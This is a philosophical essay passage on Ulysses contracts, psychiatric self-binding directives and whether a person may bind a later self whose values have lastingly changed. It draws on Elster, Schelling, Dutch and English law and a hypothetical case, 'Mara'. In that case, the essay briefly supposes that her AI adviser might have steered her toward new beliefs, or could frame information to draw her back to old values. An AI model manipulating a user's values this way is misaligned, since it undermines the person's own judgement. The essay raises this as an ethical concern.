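# Ulysses Contracts and the Right to Revert After One's Values Have Changed

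## Self-binding and the right to revert

In a Ulysses contract, a person binds their later self and tells others to ignore that self's objections. Most discussion of these contracts concerns mental illness, and the usual examples are short-lived, such as an episode of mania, a craving, or a night of drinking. A right to revert extends the idea to changes that may last for the rest of a life. A person who expects their values to change arranges in advance for someone to undo the change, or to keep the new values from controlling things such as how their money is used. But once their values have changed, the person may see nothing that needs undoing, and may refuse. The hardest question about a right to revert is who should then decide whether the arrangement takes effect.

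Writers on the subject often use "earlier self" and "changed self" as shorthand for one person before and after a change of values. Using these terms does not commit a writer to any theory of personal identity.

### Ulysses and precommitment

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he stops his rowers' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he asks for release. When he hears the song, he asks to be released, and they row on until the ship is out of range. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in Homer because a goddess has vouched for the danger, the spell lasts only while the ship is within earshot, and Ulysses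 agrees with his earlier self once he is untied.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the modern discussion its usual starting point in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His subject was precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own future options in order to secure a present aim. He wanted to show that a person who is weak and knows it can still reach, by a roundabout route, what a fully rational person would do directly. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out the five conditions that Elster placed on binding oneself:

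1. The person decides something now in order to make it more likely that they will carry out a certain decision later. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes meets this condition. A smoker who leaves the packet at home by accident does not.
2. The step must do more than add to the later options. If everything that was possible before is still possible on the same terms, the person has bound nothing.
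3. The step must start some causal process in the outside world. A firm resolution is too little, because past failures of will predict further ones.
4. Taking the step now must be easier than doing the right thing later would have been without it.
5. Binding oneself is something a person does, and merely failing to act does not count.

Elster interpreted the condition about options broadly. A smoker who tells all his friends that he is quitting can still smoke, but no longer without hearing sarcastic remarks. Elster counted the loss of that option as self-binding.

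The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has objected to the condition about the outside world, and Rothwell discusses his objection at length. Suppose a drinker hands his car keys to a friend before a party. Waldron observes that, unlike a time lock, this arrangement depends on the friend's judgement at midnight, which the drinker cannot control in advance. If the drinker's infant falls ill and everyone else at the party is drunk or has no licence, the friend must decide whether to give the keys back. Rothwell answers that losing control is the whole purpose of handing over the keys, and that a precommitment can be genuine without leading to the morally best result. She seems right about what counts as precommitment, but Waldron's observation still holds, because whoever holds the keys has to make a decision that the person who handed them over cannot make for them.

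Elster distinguishes several reasons people might have for binding themselves. One is weakness of will, which in the strict sense means acting against the judgement one holds at the moment of acting, as when a smoker lights up while believing that, all things considered, he should not.

Inconsistent time preferences require no such inner conflict. Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* gives the example of a bottle of wine that would give 2.75 units of pleasure if drunk this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after. Its owner discounts the future by dividing any pleasure that lies *t* years away by 1 + *t*. This year, the three options are worth 2.75, 5/2 = 2.5 and 9/3 = 3 to him, so he plans to wait two years. Next year, he compares 5 at once with 9/2 = 4.5 for waiting, and he opens the bottle. His choice changes only because time has passed, while his taste in wine stays the same. He could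 have guarded against this by asking the seller to store the bottle. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* explains that such reversals depend on an uneven rate of discounting. Someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage per day would not have this trouble keeping to the plan.

A person's preferences can also simply change. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines Ulysses working in an office in Troy and walking home past a bar called the Sirens. Penelope has dinner waiting and Ulysses prefers to go home, but he foresees that once his friends call out to him, he will think the bar the better choice, with his reason fully intact. Verbeek objects that Elster prescribes the same remedy here as for weakness of will, which is to put the bar out of reach, for example by taking another road. On Verbeek's reading, Elster prescribes this because he defines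 preferring one thing to another as choosing it when both are available. Nobody can then choose against their current preference, so only a smaller set of options will get Ulysses home. But taking another road explains only why he ends up at home, and gives him no reason, once he prefers the bar, to think he ought to be at home.

Verbeek's complaint distinguishes whether a device works from whether it has any authority over the person it binds. These questions rarely have different answers when the person will be grateful the next morning for having been bound.

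Two decades later, Elster (2000) returned to the subject in *Ulysses Unbound*, which separates the reasons for precommitment from the devices for it. The reasons include passion, a change of preference and inconsistency over time. The devices include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it and staying ignorant of it. Some things, such as anger, are both, since people bind themselves against it and also commit themselves to anger to get their way.

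His larger revision concerned constitutions. In 1979 he had suggested that periodic elections might be how the electorate protects itself against its own impulses. He gave this up, partly because the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster found the remark too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding, and he added that Ulysses, too, had put wax in his rowers' ears. Rothwell explains why Elster changed his view. In Elster's picture, a single mind has a part in charge that can plan for the long term and hold the impulsive parts in check. A society has no such part, because no group within it has an inherent claim to represent the general interest. Elster closed the book by conceding that he still had nothing like a systematic account, even for individuals.

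The argument about societies extends further than Elster took it, to a person whose values change for good. Suppose that the earlier and the changed self are equally able to reason, plan and restrain their impulses. They are then more like two generations under one constitution than like a planner and an impulse. In a 1979 passage that Rothwell quotes, Elster had already concluded that later generations need not feel bound by earlier ones and have no legitimate right to bind those who follow.

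### Lost reason, temptation and lasting change

The oldest examples of self-binding concern a temporary loss of reason. Elster notes that classical writers worried about passion in a broad sense that included drunkenness and psychosis, and he quotes Seneca on people who know they are unreasonable when ill and leave orders not to be obeyed at those times. The modern counterpart is the self-binding directive, in which a psychiatric patient asks for treatment even if they refuse it during a later episode. In such cases, those who carry out the instruction can say that the person objecting is temporarily unfit to judge.

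That explanation does not cover every case in which people feel sure whose side to take. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken off Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while he begs them to stop the blacksmith from searing the stump with a red-hot iron. Schelling insists that, until the iron touches him, Ahab knows exactly what is happening and what will follow if nobody treats the wound. He understands the stakes better than the sailors who overrule him. Yet nobody in the audience doubts that they did right, and when the story resumes Ahab bears them no grievance. The sailors' and the audience's confidence must therefore rest on something other than a defect in his reasoning.

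A foreseen temptation is a milder version of the same thing. The person can still reason but expects to want, for a while, something they now want not to want. Schelling asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows that he will want to watch the late movie. Elster describes a stricter arrangement at a cocaine addiction centre in Denver. A doctor in treatment could write a letter to the State Board of Medical Examiners, confessing to drug use and asking the board to revoke their licence, and the centre would post it if the doctor tested positive for cocaine. To withdraw, the doctor had to submit a notarised declaration and wait two weeks to collect the letter. If they cancelled the withdrawal during that time and later decided to withdraw after all, the two weeks started again. Many patients began the procedure, but all of them changed their mind and cancelled before the two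 weeks were up.

Andreou's analysis suggests why this sort of binding troubles people so little. She treats a person who is failing to save for old age as a series of momentary selves. They all want a comfortable retirement but disagree about who should save for it, since each would rather leave the saving to the others. Still, all of them prefer everyone saving a little to nobody saving at all.

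In a lasting change of values, the end itself is in dispute. The person's reason is intact, and nothing is due to wear off. The best-known example in philosophy is Derek Parfit's young Russian socialist, who fears that he will lose his ideals with age. Schelling asks whether we must, or even may, keep a promise to frustrate someone later if he then releases us from it. In the familiar cases, he answers, we feel bound to the earlier self who asked for our help because we will have to explain ourselves to him tomorrow, when he is sober. That explanation depends heavily on the earlier self coming back, as he does in those cases: the drinker will sober up, and Ulysses will thank his crew. After a lasting change, no recovered self will return to approve of what was done, so the people who carry out the earlier instruction will face only the person they overruled.

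One might reply that reversion, if it worked, would bring such a self back, and the restored person would be grateful. But that gratitude would be a product of the reversion, just as the changed self's contentment is a product of the change. Rothwell quotes Elster, who noticed the same circularity in the idea that a child's eventual agreement justifies what the parents did. Elster objected that almost any scheme of education could be extended until it produced the agreement that was supposed to justify it.

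Formal decision theory is of limited help. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn examines the models economists use for agents who foresee a change in their own preferences. He gives two examples, one in which new beliefs cause the change and one in which the change is intrinsic, and describes two different stories that fit each. In each example, both stories have the same model, but the sensible strategy differs. Knowing what someone will prefer, and when, is therefore not enough to determine whether they ought to bind themselves.

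Verbeek proposes a condition that the schedule leaves out. A person who wants to bind a changed self needs some reason to think that the later judgement will be worse, and foreseeing the disagreement is not enough. His character Mark is eleven and finds girls repulsive, but expects this to change because he has seen it change in slightly older boys. Verbeek thinks Mark should not commit himself now to a life of chastity. Ulysses, on his way home, has grounds to distrust the judgement he will have outside the bar. Mark has no such grounds, since what is good for a boy of sixteen may differ from what is good for a boy of eleven. Verbeek also holds that an earlier plan may be open to reconsideration when new information comes in, and a long period of reflection is likely to supply some.

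This seems right about Mark, but readers may accept it too easily, because nearly all of them have already been through the change he dreads. Schelling noticed a similar bias in his own writing about alarm clocks. He wrote only when he was awake, so he never argued from the point of view of the self who would rather stay in bed.

### The parts of a right to revert

Mara, a hypothetical person, is about to begin a year of guided reflection with an AI adviser. The adviser discusses her choices with her and helps run her affairs, working from a record of her values. Mara expects the year to change her and mostly welcomes this, but she is frightened that she might come to think family ties don't matter. Before she starts, she puts her savings in trust and signs an instruction that, if this happens, the savings will stay in trust and the adviser will return to the values she first recorded.

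A complete right to revert has five parts, and Mara has supplied two of them.

| Part | What it settles | Mara's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The recorded state of the person's values to which a reversion would return | Her values as she recorded them before the year began |
| Trigger | The event or decision that sets a reversion in motion | Her coming to think that family ties carry no weight |
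| Trigger holder | Who has the power to order a reversion or to refuse one | She names nobody |
| Test | What the trigger holder must establish before acting | She sets none |
| Expiry | When the right lapses | She gives no date |

The Denver arrangement did better on most of these points. A laboratory result triggered it, the centre held the letter, and a doctor who wanted to leave knew how long it would take. Mara's trigger is a belief, which someone has to interpret. If she stops visiting an uncle who has cheated her, somebody has to judge whether she has given up on family ties or only on the uncle.

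The missing test matters even when nobody doubts that Mara's belief has changed. She might have reached her new belief through careful thought, after learning something about her family that would have changed her mind on the day she signed, or because the adviser steered her toward it. Her instruction applies the same way in each case. It also has no expiry date, so the page she signed at thirty still governs her savings at seventy.

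Setting the terms of release involves a tradeoff that Elster identified in constitutions. If framers make a constitution easy to amend so that it never binds a country to a disastrous course, it may no longer stop the country from choosing one. Similarly, a test lenient enough to release Mara if she has reasoned well may also release her if someone has manipulated her. An early expiry date would release her in either case.

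### Restraint and alteration

Reversion also varies in what it changes back, which may be the arrangements for a person's resources, the values an AI adviser works from, or the person's own mind. Mara's instruction covers only her savings and the adviser.

Keeping the savings in trust is like tying Ulysses to the mast, because the crew restrained him without trying to change him. He longed for the Sirens as strongly as ever and kept demanding release until the ship had left them behind. Mara can likewise hold her new view, argue for it and live by it on what she earns. The trust can still release the money in ten years, whereas money she has given away may be gone for good. Those are real advantages, but a mild restraint becomes severe if it lasts for decades instead of the length of a song.

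Resetting the adviser is harder to classify. Nobody alters Mara's mind directly, so in one respect the reset only changes a tool. But an adviser that works from her old values may select and frame information in ways that draw her back towards them. Much depends on whether she knows about the reset and can stop using the adviser, because a reset she does not know about comes close to altering her.

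Changing her mind back would be outright alteration, whether by drugs, persuasion or another year of guided reflection with the opposite aim. If it succeeded, it would remove the person who objects along with the objection, so the lack of complaint would not be evidence that it was right. Ulysses, by contrast, was still visibly protesting when he was bound, even if his rowers could not hear him.

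Elster's 1979 list of methods, as Rothwell reports it, includes both restricting one's own options and working on one's own character, by strengthening the will or changing what one wants. He thought that changing one's preferences and making public promises, as the smoker does to his friends, were among the most important methods. In his examples, however, the person who works on their own character wants the result while the work is going on. Restoring someone's earlier values when they now refuse means changing their character against their present will, and an argument that justifies tying Ulysses to the mast may not justify that.

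When the year ends, Mara has come to think what she feared she would. She is lucid, remembers signing the instruction and can explain why she did, but now believes she was wrong. She asks the bank that administers the trust to release her savings, and the company that runs the adviser to leave her present values in place. The bank and the company each have two documents from her, the signed instruction, in which she anticipated this request, and a refusal to let anyone carry that instruction out. This raises the question of who may now act.

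## The view that decision-making capacity decides

The bank and the company could choose between Mara's two documents by asking whether she was able to make each decision when she signed. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. On the view that capacity decides, a later refusal cancels an earlier instruction unless the person has lost the capacity to make that decision. Hospitals and courts already apply versions of this test to psychiatric patients, so there is some evidence of how it works.

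There is a strong case for this view. Suppose that a man in a manic episode refuses treatment but cannot weigh the risks of going without it. He lacks the capacity to make that decision, so someone has to make it for him. A directive lets him make it himself in advance, instead of leaving it to a doctor, a relative or a judge. Those who follow the directive override an impaired choice, and they need not rank the values he holds when well above those he expresses when ill. He must have capacity when he writes the directive, and he can revoke it once his capacity returns.

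Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, defend this view for people who have episodes of mania separated by long periods of recovery. They hold that anyone with the capacity to make treatment decisions must be free to revoke or revise a directive. The capacity test suits mania well. In one study they cite, 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, and patients often regain it in about a month. Assessors also tend to agree when they use a structured method in settings where mania is common.

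Their main example is P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one episode, his flat was stripped of everything he owned, including the bed. When he is well, he asks for compulsory admission as soon as an episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some control". This request is awkward for the capacity view, which allows professionals to do as he asked only if he isn't really in control.

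### From drafting to treatment

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. It introduced one in 2008, after psychiatric patients' organisations had asked for a way to secure compulsory treatment before a patient became an immediate danger, and replaced it in 2020 with the Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and one policy expert. The interviews show where the procedure tends to stall.

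A Dutch patient drafts the directive with a psychiatrist while the patient is well and understands what it will mean. Some of the professionals in the study were medical directors who review and approve the finished documents. The patient can end the process by not signing, and the psychiatrist can refuse to include instructions that no hospital could carry out. Clinicians may also stop the process because of the patient's state of mind. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes an English patient, "Jessica", who became depressed while drafting her document. She still had basic capacity, but her low mood made it hard for her to imagine recovering, so the clinicians postponed the meeting until she was better. In the pilot project that Jessica joined, drafting took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a treating clinician.

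The patient also lists warning signs. P's include fast speech, irritability, going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Relatives are often the first to notice such signs. One Dutch patient told interviewers that their sister had once reported a relapse, but the staff had seen the patient the day before and thought nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks, it was clear that the sister had been right. Relatives can also raise the alarm for bad reasons. For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), Potthoff, Finke and colleagues spoke to 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany, where no law deals explicitly with self-binding. One professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and saying it was time to use it. This is a reason to let relatives ask for an assessment but not decide its result.

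In the procedure that Gergel and Owen propose, staff who see the signs first offer the treatment named in the directive. If the patient accepts, no compulsion is needed. If the patient refuses, professionals assess their capacity at once, and the refusal stands if they are found to have it. On the capacity view, the assessor's judgment therefore determines whether the directive can override a refusal. The German interviewees worried that an assessor might wrongly find that a patient has capacity or wrongly find that they lack it, so they wanted a second, independent psychiatrist to assess the patient as well.

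A Dutch psychiatrist cannot begin compulsory care without a judge's authorisation. The judge ordinarily asks whether the patient meets the general legal criterion, which centres on serious disadvantage to the patient or others. If the patient has a self-binding directive, the judge instead asks whether the circumstances described in it have arisen. According to a brochure from the Dutch information service Dwang in de zorg, the authorisation states which kinds of care staff may give without the patient's consent.

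This stage causes the most frustration. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose care everyone, including the court, agreed should start immediately. Authorisation should have been possible within three days but took longer. Because a patient can deteriorate within a couple of days, members of the research team have proposed a faster route. The psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

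Once treatment starts, staff are supposed to follow the directive, but they may not have it. In one Dutch case, a patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that the directive existed. Gergel and Owen would let patients list signs of recovery as well as signs of illness, to help doctors and tribunals judge when compulsory treatment should end. After recovery, the patient and the clinicians can review what happened and revise the directive. Several people in the Dutch study feared that these reviews happen too rarely, so staff might follow wishes the patient no longer has.

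Few Dutch patients complete a directive, and compulsory care is rarely based on one. The interviewees blamed professionals' lack of knowledge, a lack of support with drafting and the slow legal procedure. Berghmans and van der Zanden had already argued in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules could work against the patients whom self-binding was meant to empower. Each additional person who can stop the process reduces the risk of wrongful detention, but also the chance that help will arrive in time.

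Most participants in both interview studies thought self-binding was worth having because it would give patients more control and allow earlier treatment. They did not raise the philosophers' objections that a patient might legitimately change their mind or that consent might expire, and both research teams suggest that these objections may matter less in practice. This may not hold beyond the people interviewed, because the Dutch patients had all chosen to write a directive and most of the Germans had never used the arrangement they were discussing. Both studies also concern illnesses from which people recover, so they give little guidance about someone who never returns to their earlier view.

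### Capacity to create, use and revoke

American states have tried several rules for revocation. Srebnik and Kim (2006), in *Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives*, compared the 21 states that then had specific statutes on psychiatric advance directives. They used a standard four-part model of capacity: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating how those facts apply to oneself, and reasoning about the options.

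The law presumes that adults have the capacity to create a directive, and Srebnik and Kim think the presumption is sound. When they tested 80 outpatients with severe mental illness, the median scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning were close to the maximum. They recommend a formal assessment only where there is a specific reason to doubt someone's capacity.

A directive usually takes effect when the patient can no longer give informed consent. Hawaii, Pennsylvania and Washington also let people choose their own condition for when it takes effect, such as spending a large amount of money in a short time. Of 106 people who wrote directives in a study by Srebnik and Kim's team, 62 chose their own condition, most often the use of crisis services or admission to hospital. Someone may meet the chosen condition and still have capacity, and the three states' laws did not explain what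 should happen then.

A person with capacity can always revoke a directive. The states differed over people who have lost it.

| State | Could a person without capacity revoke a directive in 2006? |
|---|---|
| Most states with a specific statute | No |
| Arizona and Washington | The person chose when writing the directive |
| Michigan and Kentucky | Yes, if the person could communicate the wish |
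| Maryland | The statute did not address the question |

Washington was the only state whose statute specified what clinicians should do if a patient without capacity protested. Clinicians could treat the directive as voluntary consent and go ahead, but only if they did not need physical force or restraint. A patient who resisted physically could therefore prevent treatment under the directive, even after choosing to make it irrevocable. Clinicians would then need another legal ground, such as the ordinary rules for involuntary commitment.

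Srebnik and Kim recommend letting people choose whether their directive is revocable, partly because patients disagree about it. Only 57% of the 106 participants wanted their directive to be irrevocable while they lacked capacity. In practice, nobody revoked a whole directive in any of the 487 crises, though in 105 of those crises the patient changed their mind about a particular instruction, usually about whether to go to hospital.

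The choice that Arizona and Washington offer fits the capacity view well, because it lets people who have capacity decide how much weight others should give their objections if they lose capacity. Neither state allows the kind of directive Mara would need, one that she could not revoke while she still had capacity.

### Directives that bind people who still have capacity

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, call a directive capacity-sensitive if it overrides only refusals made without capacity, and capacity-insensitive if it also overrides refusals made with capacity. They reviewed 50 academic articles on self-binding and found that many did not make clear which kind they were about.

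The distinction matters because several of the best-known objections apply to only one kind of directive. Some critics cite John Stuart Mill's argument that a contract to become a slave is void, since it gives up the liberty that makes contracts worth respecting. This is a serious objection to a capacity-insensitive directive, but it has much less force against a capacity-sensitive one, which the patient can revoke for as long as they have decision-making capacity.

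The most common reason for self-binding in the review, mentioned in 38 of the 50 articles, was that it promotes the patient's autonomy. The patient's wellbeing and the prevention of harm came next, in 24. Among the reasons against, 26 articles mentioned the concern that directives reduce autonomy, 21 raised problems of implementation, and 18 discussed the difficulty of assessing capacity. Questions of personal identity, including whether the past self's wishes should take priority over the present self's, also came up in 18. These counts are little guide to how good each reason is, because the reviewers counted every reason that an article mentioned, even if its author rejected it, and only seven of the articles contained empirical evidence.

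Autonomy comes first on both lists, and the reviewers think this is partly because people use the word in different ways. It can mean living by one's considered judgements and long-term plans, or being free to do what one wants now. Forcing treatment on someone who asked for it in advance may serve the first kind of autonomy and reduce the second. This explanation works for P, whose long-term plans stay the same from one recovery to the next, but it would not settle Mara's case, because her considered judgements and plans have changed.

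Restricting self-binding to people who have lost capacity could delay treatment. Early treatment is much of the appeal of self-binding, and twelve of the reviewed articles gave it as a reason for the practice. One of the researchers on the review said that patients admitted at the start of a crisis will probably spend less time in hospital (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). But patients are also most likely to still have capacity at that stage. A strict capacity test could therefore make professionals wait until much of the damage that the patient feared has happened.

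### Using the directive to assess capacity

Gergel and Owen try to get around this problem by using the directive in the assessment itself. Ordinarily, an assessor looks at how the patient is behaving and reasoning at the time. Someone in the early stages of mania may explain coherently what they want, and an assessor who has never met them may see nothing wrong. If the patient wrote a directive when well, the assessor can compare the patient's current behaviour and reasoning with the patient's own description of how they think when well and when ill.

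Gergel and Owen criticised the 2008 Dutch law for not requiring an assessment of capacity. One woman's directive under that law authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if she showed at least two of eight warning signs, which included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner. People do these things for many reasons, and Gergel and Owen argue that nobody should lose their liberty over them unless an assessor also finds that they have lost capacity. According to *The role of patient competence in the new Dutch statute* (Vellinga, Hein and colleagues, 2021), the 2020 law gives capacity a more central place. If a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate must try to work out what the patient would decide with it.

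In England and Wales, an independent review of mental health law recommended that the law support people in writing "advance choice documents", which record their wishes about care in case they are detained. The reforms that followed led to the Mental Health Act 2025. Self-binding is a separate matter, and Stephenson and colleagues wrote in a February 2026 case report that it had no legal support there. Jessica's document could guide the two doctors and the approved mental health professional who had to agree on her detention, but it could not bind them.

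Jessica's case shows why a record from the time of drafting is useful. As her mania grew worse, she rejected the document and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, since the clinicians had postponed a meeting because of her depression. But the document contained a note in her own words saying that her thinking had recovered, a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity, and her description of how she behaves when manic. The clinicians who read it do not seem to have found the decision especially hard. At least thirteen professionals dealt with her during the crisis, but only two recorded using the document in their plans, and both came from a team with members in the pilot project.

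Gergel and Owen's proposal risks being circular. They write that a directive would make the threshold for finding a loss of capacity depend more on the patient's own views. If this means that the patient's history helps an assessor notice a real loss of ability, the proposal is still capacity-sensitive. But if an assessor finds that P lacks capacity simply because he shows the signs listed in his directive, the directive in effect binds him while he still has capacity. The proposal seems defensible only if assessors are free to conclude that P can decide even when he shows every sign on the list. P would then sometimes be left untreated at the point when he most wanted help.

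### What the test would say about Mara

Mara understands what will happen to her savings if the bank releases them, has weighed this and still wants the money. She does as well on the four abilities in Srebnik and Kim's model as she did before the year began. A capacity test therefore gives the bank and the company no ground for overriding her refusal.

Someone who holds the capacity view can accept this. Adults are entitled to change their minds about their families, and Mara has no more right to bind a later self who can decide than P has to bind himself after he recovers. But this makes her instruction nearly useless to her, because it would protect her only if the year damaged her ability to reason, which is not what she was afraid of. How she came to her new belief would not matter, as long as she could still reason well at the end.

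Defenders of the capacity view have another reason to favour Mara's refusal. P has been manic many times and knows from experience what he is asking others to prevent. Srebnik and Kim point out that people who write psychiatric directives usually know the relevant treatments well, unlike most people who write end-of-life instructions. Mara had full capacity when she signed, but she had never held the view she was guarding against, so she was guessing what it would be like to hold it and how good her reasons might be.

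The idea of capacity might be widened to cover distorted values, most promisingly through appreciation, the ability to apply information to oneself. Patients with mania often lack appreciation because they cannot see that they are ill. This is a factual error, which an assessor can point out without criticising their values. Mara does not seem to be making this kind of error. She knows that her values have changed and that her earlier self would have been horrified. An assessor who says she fails to appreciate that the change was bad for her is assuming that her earlier self was right, which is the point in dispute.

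Another option is to set a higher standard when a decision could do more harm. Srebnik and Kim describe this as common clinical practice and add that an assessor must still look at the patient's abilities, and cannot simply ask whether the patient agrees with the doctor. In Mara's case, the harm is hard to measure. Giving away the savings might be a disaster by her old values and a sensible use of money by her new ones. An assessor who demands more of her because the stakes are high has to choose which values to judge the stakes by.

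Gergel and Owen suggest comparing a person's present values with their history. This seems neutral, because the standard comes from the patient and the assessor need not approve of it. An atheist doctor could notice that a patient's sudden religious enthusiasm was out of character without taking any view on religion. But if being out of character were enough to show a loss of capacity, every deep change of mind would count as one, including Mara's and that of anyone who lost their faith or left a political party after thirty years.

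Gergel and Owen avoid that result because they rely on more than inconsistency. They regard mania as a disorder that interrupts a person's usual values, and they say that worries about permanent change hardly arise because patients recover. When Jessica is manic, she cares more about avoiding weight gain than about calming her symptoms, so she stops taking olanzapine. Many people with full capacity refuse drugs for the same reason, so her concern about weight does not by itself show that she lacks capacity. If she does lack capacity when she refuses, it must be because mania prevents her from weighing this concern against the others.

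Mara could have tried to settle the question in advance by writing that anyone who finds her indifferent to family ties should treat her as lacking capacity. Her instruction would resemble P's list of warning signs but work differently. P's talk about philosophy is evidence of mania because it has come before his past manic episodes, and an assessor can check whether he is manic this time. Mara's indifference is the change she was worried about, and it need not be a sign of any further problem an assessor could look for.

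An assessor can apply a somewhat broader test of capacity without judging what a person values, by asking whether something has interfered with their ability to weigh one thing against another. A person whose values have changed may still pass that test. To count Mara's new belief as a loss of capacity, an assessor would need to know which influences make the values they produce illegitimate. What happens to her savings would then depend on the answer, and calling this a test of capacity would obscure that.

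## The view that the present self may always refuse

Defenders of the present self argue that Mara should be free to take back something she gave up on purpose, because nobody can sign away the power to change their mind. The fact that she passes a capacity test does not explain why she should have that freedom. On their view, as long as Mara can decide for herself, she can cancel any reversion, even if someone else has the authority to start it.

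### Irrevocable directives in law

English law already follows this rule for refusals of medical treatment. HE was a young woman who signed an advance directive refusing blood transfusions while she was a Jehovah's Witness. She later turned to Islam, but had not cancelled the document in writing when she became too ill to make decisions. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), Mr Justice Munby accepted that a competent adult's advance refusal stays binding after the adult loses capacity. But he decided that HE's refusal had lapsed because it rested on a faith she had since left.

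He also ruled that a clause making a directive irrevocable is contrary to public policy and void, according to a 2012 paper from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers. The same applies to a clause that only makes revocation harder, for example by requiring it in writing. A medical directive therefore could not impose a two-week wait like the one at the Denver addiction centre.

Parliament put advance refusals into statute with the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Ruck Keene (2026) explains in *Advance Decisions* that a person with capacity can withdraw a refusal at any time, without writing anything down. A refusal also lapses if the person does something clearly inconsistent with it, and they cannot prevent this by telling others to ignore what they do. A woman known as E, who had severe anorexia, tried to prevent it with an instruction much like the one Ulysses gave his rowers. She wrote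 that behaviour contrary to her directive should not count as a change of decision. In 2012 Mr Justice Peter Jackson said that he would have held this instruction invalid, although his decision did not depend on it.

The courts have since gone further than the capacity view requires. *University Hospitals Birmingham v PW* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022) concerned Mrs W, who had Alzheimer's disease and had refused blood in a 2001 directive. Mr Justice Poole held that what a person does after losing capacity can also invalidate an earlier refusal. Ruck Keene points out that the opposite rule could oblige doctors to withhold treatment from a patient begging for it.

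None of these cases involved a patient who had asked for treatment and then competently refused it. Bielby (2012), in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, infers from HE that English courts would consider it unlawful to enforce such a request. He still thinks these arrangements deserve serious consideration, and suggests that the law might distinguish an irrevocable choice from one a person can revoke only under certain constraints. Munby's rule leaves little room for this distinction because it also invalidates conditions on revocation.

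The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the capacity test. Its first General Comment (2014) says that states may not deny people the legal power to decide because of an actual or supposed lack of mental ability, and that forced psychiatric treatment violates their rights. The Committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them. People may still plan ahead, and should choose for themselves when a directive takes effect and ends. The comment does not make clear what should happen to someone like P, the former electrician who asks for compulsory admission when well and then refuses it when manic. The comment is also an interpretation of a treaty, and national courts need not follow it.

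The legal authorities give at most weak support to the claim that Mara may cancel her instruction about the savings. They concern medical treatment, and property law is much stricter. Someone who gives money away permanently usually cannot get it back by changing their mind. If Mara is entitled to cancel, it must be for a reason other than these authorities.

### Releasing oneself from a promise

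One possible reason is that Mara made the promise to herself. Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If Mara had promised her mother, she would have needed her mother's agreement to be released, but she both made and received this promise.

Philosophers have long suspected that this makes a promise to oneself empty. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, takes the classic version of the problem from Marcus Singer's 1959 article *On Duties to Oneself*. It has three premises:

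1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Anyone who has a right against a person can give it up and so release that person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

Suppose that Mara has a duty to herself. By the first premise, she has a right against herself. By the second, she can give up that right and release herself from the duty, but by the third, she cannot release herself. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself, in which case Mara's promise never bound her.

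Most of Singer's critics deny that duties to oneself come with a power of release. Muñoz keeps the power and rejects the third premise. He says that a student who enrols in a class has to attend, but can end that obligation by signing a form to drop the class. The idea behind Singer's premise goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a sovereign who can repeal any law is not bound by the law, because whoever can be free at will is already free. Muñoz borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply that the law binds the sovereign until he repeals it, just as a rope can bind someone even if it would fall off at the slightest movement.

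Muñoz also tests Hobbes's principle in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊ means "it is permissible that", the principle becomes

◊◊*p* → ◊*p*

The principle is that whatever one may make permissible is already permissible. In Muñoz's counterexample, he may ask his neighbour Carol for permission to ride her bicycle, and if she agrees, he may ride it. But if he never asks, riding it is wrong. The principle is therefore not a truth of logic, and a duty that one has the power to end can still be a duty until one ends it.

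Muñoz accepts that, on this defence, a duty to oneself gives a person no reason to comply with it. He holds that a reason against doing something must keep its force whether or not one goes on to do it. A duty to oneself loses its force, because he thinks that deciding to act against it amounts to consenting, which cancels the duty. He compares it to a promise to drive a friend home from the airport when the friend would happily get home another way. The promise is a reason not to leave the friend stranded without warning, but it is no reason to drive, since a phone call would end the duty.

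Paul Schofield thinks that a duty does not bind a person who can waive it herself. In a passage that Schaab quotes in *Binding Oneself*, Schofield compares such a person to a detainee who has the keys to her own handcuffs. On its own, this objection helps Mara. Nobody can hold her to her promise now, whether it never bound her, as Singer would say, or bound her only until she cancelled it, as Muñoz would.

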